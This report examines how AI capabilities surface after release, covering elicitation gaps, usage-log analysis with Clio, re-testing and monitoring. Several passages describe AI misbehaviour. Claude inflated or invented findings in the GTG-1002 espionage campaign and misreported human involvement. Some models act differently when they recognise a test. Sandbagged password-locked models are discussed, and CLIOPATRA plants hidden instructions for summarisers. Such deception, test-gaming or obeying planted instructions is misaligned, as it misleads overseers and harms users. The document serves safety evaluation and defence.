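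This is decent evidence that some failures are predictable before anyone sees them. But the larger query sets were still small enough to test directly, and nobody has checked such a forecast against billions of real queries. The later queries were the same kind as the test queries, whereas real users change their approach when something fails. The researchers also had to name the behaviour in advance.

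### Rare abilities and undrawn ones

Testers will eventually find a rare ability if they take enough samples, but more samples will not help them find an *undrawn* ability, one that needs a method they have not tried. Its rate in their tests is zero, so the chance of seeing it in *N* samples, 1 − (1 − 0)^*N*, is zero however large *N* is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every run would have failed, whether the testers did ten or 10,000. The 3/*n* limit would be correct in both cases, but only for runs capped at 10 million tokens.

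*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed. Without guidance, they failed the vast majority again, often by making similar mistakes. When the second attempt began with feedback on the first, the success rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A tester who only repeated the run would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not do the tasks it solved with feedback.

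Once a model is public, a million users try far more methods than a test team does. Suppose one use in 100,000 involves an unusual technique that works half the time. A test suite without the technique will never find the ability, but at a million uses a day the ability will appear about five times daily. Replaying old conversations doesn't solve this. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, requests written for an older model may never exercise a new one's tools, and skewing the sample towards risky conversations would not help. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and more tests of the same kind cannot correct for that.

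### How much ordinary testing leaves out

Nobody knows a model's true limit, so researchers can only compare its results under ordinary effort to draw out its abilities with its results under the best effort so far. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software-repair tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with little money. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor improved an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

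The figures from 2026 mostly concern how long a model may work. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated the longest hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. On that evidence, a report that gave only the 2-hour figure would have understated the length of task the models could complete by a factor of seven.

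The gap also seems to be growing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and added data from two of AISI's hacking tests. Newer models usually gained more from the larger budgets, so a fixed budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and call their results a lower bound on what such methods can draw out.

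Extra effort does not always help. Every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a negligible gain from larger budgets for one model on a hacking benchmark, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra did no better with higher reasoning effort (a change of −1.0 points, within the range of chance) or when the researchers combined three runs. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, but ordinary users have no answer key.

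The best method for bringing out a model's hidden abilities may not be the best for long. To compare methods, researchers sometimes train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test which techniques bring it out. A 2025 comparison concluded that editing the model's internal activity (activation steering) did not work, and recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied the edit differently and matched fine-tuning on eleven such models. These cases are artificial, since the researchers knew what they had hidden, but a tester who relied on the 2025 comparison would have dismissed a method that works.

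Testers with a fixed budget must also choose between more runs and longer runs. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 10,000 runs of a single task would cost around $100,000, and even if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Shorter runs would allow more repetitions, but every run might end before the ability could show.

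### Whether detection is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On Monitorability of AI* (2024). He argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to foresee certain capabilities before they appear, because the systems are complex, human understanding is limited, and emergent behaviour is unpredictable.

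Testing before release can miss rare abilities because no full list of a model's abilities exists, and no set of failures proves that an ability is absent. But a tester who cares about one ability doesn't need a full list. They can fine-tune the model for that task, allow a large budget and see how far it gets. This gives real evidence about that ability but very little about any other.

Limits on human understanding make only some abilities hard to detect. People can see that a model broke into a computer without knowing how. The problem is much more serious when nobody can judge the result, as might happen with a novel scientific argument or a very long plan.

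The point about emergence is the weakest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and Jones and colleagues forecast some behaviours from tests in which those behaviours had not yet occurred. Williams and colleagues found, in hindsight, that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. One fairly common behaviour caught in hindsight is limited evidence. It refutes the claim that such behaviours are never foreseeable, but not Yampolskiy's claim, which covers only *certain* capabilities.

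Yampolskiy is probably right that no method will foresee everything, but detection can still be useful because a monitor on a released model only needs to catch an ability soon after it first appears. For example, if a behaviour occurs once a day and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each occurrence, the chance that it catches at least one within 30 days is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

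That calculation assumes that each occurrence has the same independent chance of being caught. A monitor that checks for the wrong signs will keep missing the ability however often it appears, and one that checks for too many will produce so many false alarms that the real cases are hard to find. Late detection is also much less useful if the first occurrence does irreversible harm. Late detection works best for abilities that appear repeatedly, do limited damage each time and leave a trace that somebody thought to look for.

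## Finding new abilities in usage records

The most complete evidence of what a released model does is in its usage records, the stored prompts, outputs and tool actions from real use. The company that runs the model holds these records and may add millions of messages to them every day. No team could read them all, and many users would object to staff reading their messages. Some companies therefore have language models read the records and report patterns to staff.

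### How a log-analysis pipeline works

The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. It groups conversations by what they contain, so analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

An analyst first draws a random sample of conversations, often hundreds of thousands, and can narrow it, for example to those in which Claude operated a computer.

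Clio then extracts attributes, called *facets*, from each conversation. Ordinary code computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The prompt instructs the model to leave out private details.

Next, a separate model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A large sample can produce thousands of groups. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

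A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and short description for the group. An automated check then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio files the rest under broader headings and displays them on a map, where analysts can see, for example, which groups are growing.

People do the last step, which is reviewing the groups of conversations. Most analysts see only titles, descriptions and counts, but if a group suggests abuse, a few authorised staff can read the conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically for appearing in one.

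Clio's grouping loses much of the detail in a conversation. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio placed the request in the group "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation", under the heading "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". These labels give the general subject of the request but do not record whether the advice worked.

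The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which would come to about $4,900 for ten million.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found about 3% wrong.

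To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which is what safety staff care most about.

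These tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject. The 19,476 conversations covered 20 planted subjects, with nearly a thousand each on average, and the tests did not check whether Clio could find a new ability that appeared in only a few conversations. The 94% result is therefore very little evidence that Clio would find a new ability.

For the privacy test, a prompted model audited 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a specific group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers.

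### What companies have used it for

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer, then ran Clio on conversations in which it did so. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. The published examples are discoveries about users' behaviour, and none clearly reveals anything new about what the model could do.

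Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it much more widely. In one study, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. In spring 2026 Anthropic also let three outside institutions design their own studies of its usage data.

Anthropic ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each of the three institutions, Stanford, Oxford and METR. METR's sample came from Claude Code over a period that included the release of a new model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. This works much better for finding new abilities than a single snapshot, because the product stays roughly the same while the model changes. Anthropic's staff reviewed every group by hand before sharing the results.

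### Telling a new ability from a new topic

A new group on the map usually means that people have started asking for something. A rise in questions about tax returns, for example, probably reflects the time of year. The records suggest a new ability only if they show the model succeeding at a task that it failed in tests or that testers never tried.

The strongest sign of a new ability is a completed task that the model had seemed unable to do in tests, but finding one requires recording whether tasks succeeded. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with employees' Claude Code sessions. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each had succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the success rate at the hardest level doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4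 to 3.3. These changes suggest that Claude became more capable, but the employees may also have become better at using the tool, and Claude was judging its own work.

Unusual combinations of tools are another sign of new abilities. Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The calls included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could analyse them only one at a time, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. It can see that an agent used a laboratory tool, for example, but not that the same agent had just searched the literature and written a program to plan the experiment.

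New uses by experts are informative because experts can judge the results. If structural engineers keep returning with harder calculations, the model is probably getting the earlier ones right. One-off expert use is much weaker evidence, and usage records may not show what actually happened. For example, Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

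### How long agents work unattended

Longer unattended runs are the easiest of these signs to measure. Anthropic timed each *turn* in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

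The increase was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, whereas the 45 minutes is elapsed time, which a faster model would shorten. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much ability goes unused.

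Usage records reflect users' habits. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were watching and stepping in when needed.

A long run can also be a bad sign. In 17% of interruptions, people stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic says the recent decline in the longest turns may be partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Run length is therefore a poor signal of ability unless the analyst also knows whether the task succeeded and which model version did it.

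Agents on the public API seem to work under closer supervision. Claude classified 73% of tool calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### False alarms

Suppose a company searches 10 million conversations for an ability that appears in 10 of them. Its detector catches 99% of the true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It will find about 10 true cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but the ability is so rare that only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For true cases to make up half the flags, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall to about one in a million.

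If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the 10,000 false alarms would take about 1,700 hours. This is why companies add a second stage. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes cheap automated screening of everything in health care, followed by human review of the flagged cases. A company can also put a more accurate model between the automated screening and the human review. If that model keeps 95% of the true cases and only 1% of the false alarms, about 9 true cases and 100 false alarms remain, which a person could check in about 18 hours.

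That result assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. If the second model makes many of the same mistakes as the detector and lets 30% of the false alarms through, people will have 3,000 false alarms to check. The second stage also cannot recover cases that the detector missed.

Grouping the flags helps because false alarms tend to involve the same types of request. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's separate ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A reviewer can dismiss hundreds of Dungeons & Dragons conversations at once, but doing the same with the security questions would be risky because a new hacking ability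 would probably show up there.

All of this assumes the company knows which ability it is looking for. Nobody can measure a 99% catch rate for an unidentified ability, because there are no examples to test the detector on.

### The GTG-1002 case

Patterns of use sometimes reveal an ability. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, run by a group it calls GTG-1002. The operators had split the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and had told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which is far too fast for a person to direct each step.

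Over the next ten days, Anthropic's staff mapped the operation, banned the accounts, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. They concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. They estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. It had expected such abilities to develop, but was struck by how quickly they did.

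The ability depended on both the model and the group's software. The operators used mostly standard open-source security tools, which they connected to Claude with a system they built themselves. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside critics objected to the report's lack of *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacking computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90%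 autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the 90% figure, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some people called the account "made up".

The missing indicators are a serious fault because they make the account impossible to check, but they do not show that it was made up. Beaumont's point shows that the techniques were not new, but Anthropic's claim was mainly about who carried them out, and running known techniques against many targets with little supervision is itself an ability worth knowing about. The 80 to 90% figure is the weakest part of the account. It depends on how one counts a unit of work, and Anthropic could see only what went through Claude, so it may have missed work that the operators did elsewhere.

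Anthropic has continued to publish cases of misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels beside Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

### What the records leave out

Companies delete usage records, and an ability recognised in October is hard to trace back to July if the July conversations are gone. Plushcap's *August 2025 Summaries* (2025) reports that Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who agree to let it train models on their data. The change did not apply to business customers or API users.

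Contracts also limit which usage records can be studied. The 2026 pilot with outside researchers included no Team, Enterprise or API data, and even Anthropic's safety investigations exclude some customers whose agreements forbid the company to keep their data. This is a serious gap, because businesses that build their own harnesses are among the most likely to find new abilities in a model.

Privacy protection removes detail from what remains. Suppose again that an ability appears in 10 of 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about one of them, and Clio would not show a group that small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Removing the minimum group size, as safety staff do, only partly helps, because k-means will probably put a lone case in a group with the most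 similar conversations, and the group's title will describe those instead. In ordinary studies, Anthropic's rules also bar employees from reading raw conversations, so an analyst who notices an unusual group cannot read its conversations to see whether the model succeeded.

The protection may also be weaker than the tests suggested. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions for the summarising models. When they knew an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the patient's medical history from up to 65% of conversations, with almost no wrong answers. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

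Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that outside auditors could not identify any user in the pilot data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could use knowledge of a study's design to plant conversations that exploit it. An attack on the live system might require millions of planted conversations, so the practical danger is uncertain.

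*Urania* (2025) instead offers a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. It adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. This gives much stronger protection, but a finding that rests on one person's conversation cannot reliably appear in the results.

The company's own models also do most of the reading. A model that doesn't recognise an achievement as unusual will summarise it as routine, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the API data behind its 2026 measurements to check for such mistakes. The hidden instructions in *CLIOPATRA* made a summariser reveal too much, and similar instructions could presumably make one describe a dangerous conversation as harmless.

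### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders who cannot see a company's records can study public collections of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a better place to look for new abilities because it contains more conversations in which users deliberately test what a model can do, although its users are not typical.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study, also examined public records of tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a public registry, then used a language model to remove irrelevant entries, leaving 177,436 tools from 19,388 programs called MCP servers. The model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or change something. Human checkers agreed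 with 81% of the model's labels.

Tools that let agents make changes, such as editing files or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This trend is of interest to the UK's financial authorities, who took part in a trial of the method.

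Public tools can give early warning of new abilities. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. An evaluator could use a list of public tools to decide which ones to connect to a model in the next round of tests.

A download shows that somebody installed a tool, but not that an agent used it or succeeded with it. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The counts also omit private tools and most servers that run remotely, so they probably reflect what developers are trying out more than routine use.

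The method may become less informative as agents change. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and download counts don't show what agents did with the browser. For these tools, Stein suggests tracking *skills*, the written workflows that people publish to tell an agent how to use its tools for a particular job. Coding agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of such help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin to build their own tools as they need them.

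## Testing released models again

Usage records cover only what people have already tried, so somebody has to test a released model again to find out whether it can do anything else. Because the weights are usually the same as at release, the tester must change the harness, the budget or the questions. With an open-weight model, the tester can also change the weights.

### What should set off a re-test

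In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments about every three months, and also whenever significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. They noted that new techniques for enhancing a model can change the risk.

Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a new ability first. If an ability comes within reach at a random moment between two quarterly tests, the next test is six weeks away on average. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to events such as new releases. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so the older model had a successor before its first quarterly re-test would have been due.

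A new harness or prompting method is a better trigger for re-testing, since it can raise the scores of a model that has not changed. But people publish harnesses all the time. A workable rule might be to re-test when a new method clearly improves any company's model on a relevant benchmark, because it may well improve others too. An unexpected rise on a cheap routine test can also justify running an expensive one. An incident is the most specific trigger, but by then the harm may have happened.

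Developers' frameworks have mostly tied re-testing to the developer's own actions. Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The February 2026 version relies on Risk Reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and changes such as opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

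Anthropic's older rule came closest to covering improvements made by outsiders, but six months is a long time to wait when a harness can add 30 points in an afternoon. The frameworks also differ on how often to retest, and researchers have not settled the question. General risk-management standards treat monitoring and review as part of every stage, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* left both out to keep its scope manageable.

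In August 2026 OpenAI assessed the updated GPT-5.6 models against its risk thresholds, found that neither reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and kept the safeguards it had used for the original release. It ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, which is the right setting. OpenAI calls the results an upper bound, but they are not, because a better harness could still raise them, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also says it continues to test GPT-5.6's safeguards during deployment, but those tests check whether the protections hold, not what the model could do without them.

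### Repeating the old tests

The simplest re-test runs the old questions in a new harness. The tester should also rerun them in the old harness, on the same day and with the same budget, to distinguish the effect of the harness from a change in the model. If the score rises only in the new harness, the harness probably explains the gain. If it rises in both, the developer may have updated the model.

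Old questions also become less reliable as tests. A fixed set of weights cannot learn the answers after release, but a harness with a web browser can look them up, and an updated version of the model may have been trained on them.

Chance is the other problem. Suppose a model passed 50 of 100 tasks at release and passes 60 of 100 comparable tasks today. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance variation in a measurement, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks. For the difference between two such rates it is

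√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07.

The rise of 0.10 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2, so it is weak evidence of a real change. With 400 tasks in each round, the standard error would halve to 0.035 and the same rise would be about 2.9 standard errors. A tester using the usual threshold would detect a true 10-point rise about 30% of the time with 100 tasks per round and about 82% of the time with 400.

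Using the same tasks in both rounds can make a change much easier to detect. In this *paired* test, only the tasks whose result changed count. If, out of 100 tasks, the model newly passes 12 and newly fails 2, the net gain is 10 and the test statistic is (12 − 2)/√(12 + 2), or about 2.7. If it newly passes 30 and newly fails 20, the net gain is the same but the statistic is 10/√50, or about 1.4, no better than without pairing. Pairing therefore helps when a model tends to pass and fail the same tasks each time. Running each task several times in each round reduces the remaining noise.

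Published comparisons often fall short of this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If the tasks were graded pass or fail with about even odds, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. The test's partial credit reduces that error, but a 5.5-point lead on so few tasks is still weak evidence that Astra is better. A comparison on the 113 shared tasks would be more informative.

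The scoring rule also matters. In another test, on work with spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI counted a question only if Astra answered it correctly in all five attempts, which it did for 62.5% of the questions. A model would get about the same score if it had an independent 91% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, or if it always answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failed the rest. The all-five rule suits a customer who needs reliable work, but someone looking for a dangerous ability should also count the questions that the model got right at least once.

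Testers who check many abilities should expect false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a laboratory that re-tests 40 abilities every quarter will see about two statistically significant differences per round, or eight a year, even if nothing has changed. It can re-test each flagged ability with fresh samples and act only if the difference appears again.

### Letting a model propose the tests

Old tests cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive that starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. It proposes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring method, and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how the subject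 does. A filter compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards it if it is not "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times, and the system records a discovered capability if it succeeds consistently or a failure if it fails consistently.

GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject in 5,000 rounds, which produced 1,330 new tasks at roughly ten cents each. The tasks included puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

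Lu and colleagues then asked people to check the results. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic grades agreed well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that were real with the share of real successes that the grader identified. However, the grader counted slightly too many attempts as successes, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult, where a surprising new ability would probably appear.

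One of the paper's examples suggests that human review also needs care. The paper presents GPT-4o's description of a solid object, worked out from three flat views, as a surprising success in spatial reasoning, but the answer describes a pyramid 3 units high and then gives its total height as 5. The task also seems inconsistent. Read literally, the front view shows a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle, which would make the object 7 units high, while the side view makes it 5.

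The system's findings also depend on which model proposes the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, and GPT-4o remained the subject, it produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had, and they were more abstract and interdisciplinary. A model that examines itself may therefore miss whole areas. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models and treat the method as an addition to existing tests.

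Their experiments used single text exchanges in which the subject reasoned step by step, without tools. The method therefore covers a wider range of questions but with little effort on each, so it would not find an ability that needs a good harness or 30 million tokens. Some later tools have a similar structure but a different purpose. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, has one model hold long simulated conversations with another while a third judges the transcripts. It looks for misbehaviour such as deception, so its results mostly concern propensity.

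### Fine-tuning to find the ceiling

Testers can also fine-tune an open-weight model to look for the upper limit of its capabilities. OpenAI did this in a 2025 study of its gpt-oss models and called the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

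The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. The fine-tuned model seemed only slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the models.

The company ran this study before release and had an interest in the outcome. However, anyone with enough computing power can repeat it afterwards, a check that closed models do not allow. The result is an upper limit only for the data, training method and budget that the researchers used. Better training tasks could later raise that limit, so worst-case studies need repeating, as ordinary tests do.

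### Detecting silent changes in a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can alter it without telling customers. It may replace the weights with a newer version, fine-tune them, or store them at lower numerical precision (*quantisation*) to save money. Customers can detect some of these changes from the model's answers alone.

In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed *model equality testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. A scoring function measures how similar any two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the reference answers about as much as they resemble one another. To judge whether the difference between these two similarities is large, the tester can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and see how often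 the difference is at least as big.

With about 10 samples per prompt, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

An outsider has no reference copy of a closed model, but can save a large set of its answers on the day of release and compare later answers with them. This has to start before anything looks wrong. The comparison detects changes in the text, which may have nothing to do with ability. Quantisation can change the wording of many answers while barely affecting test scores, and an update that adds one rare skill might hardly change the answers to ordinary prompts.

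Scores can mislead in the same way. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but every number in their test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, added numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version had shown much ability to distinguish primes from other numbers.

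### Where the tests run out

A re-test can detect a gain only if the model's first score left enough room for one. Suppose a model passed 96 of 100 tasks at release and now passes all of them. Four tasks have changed from fail to pass, and the chance of four changes all going the same way by luck is one in eight, so even a perfect score would not be convincing evidence of improvement.

Tests of long tasks have a similar limit. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, by fitting a curve of success against how long the tasks take humans. In 2026 it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. It published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

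If a hypothetical test set has only ten tasks longer than 16 hours and a model has even odds on each, chance alone typically moves its pass rate on them by about 16 points. The top of the curve then depends on a few tasks and on how the tester treats doubtful cases. A model's measured horizon might therefore be "at least 16 hours" both at release and a year later, even if a better harness had doubled its actual horizon.

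Longer tasks would fix this, but timing three people on each of thirty new 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work before any model attempted them. The alternative is to test smaller steps of a long task and infer performance on the whole, which misses failures that come from losing track of the work over several days.

### Government tests of released models

Governments can test open-weight models without asking the developer. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested Chinese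 open-weight models after their release.

CAISI's most striking results concerned safeguards and propensity. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. These weaknesses are serious, but they are not evidence of new capabilities.

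CAISI is an American government body comparing Chinese models with American ones, and its choice of benchmarks and comparison models matters. Outsiders can check much of its work because the weights are public. Public weights also limit what a government can do about a worrying result, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Was GPT-6's protein design found late?

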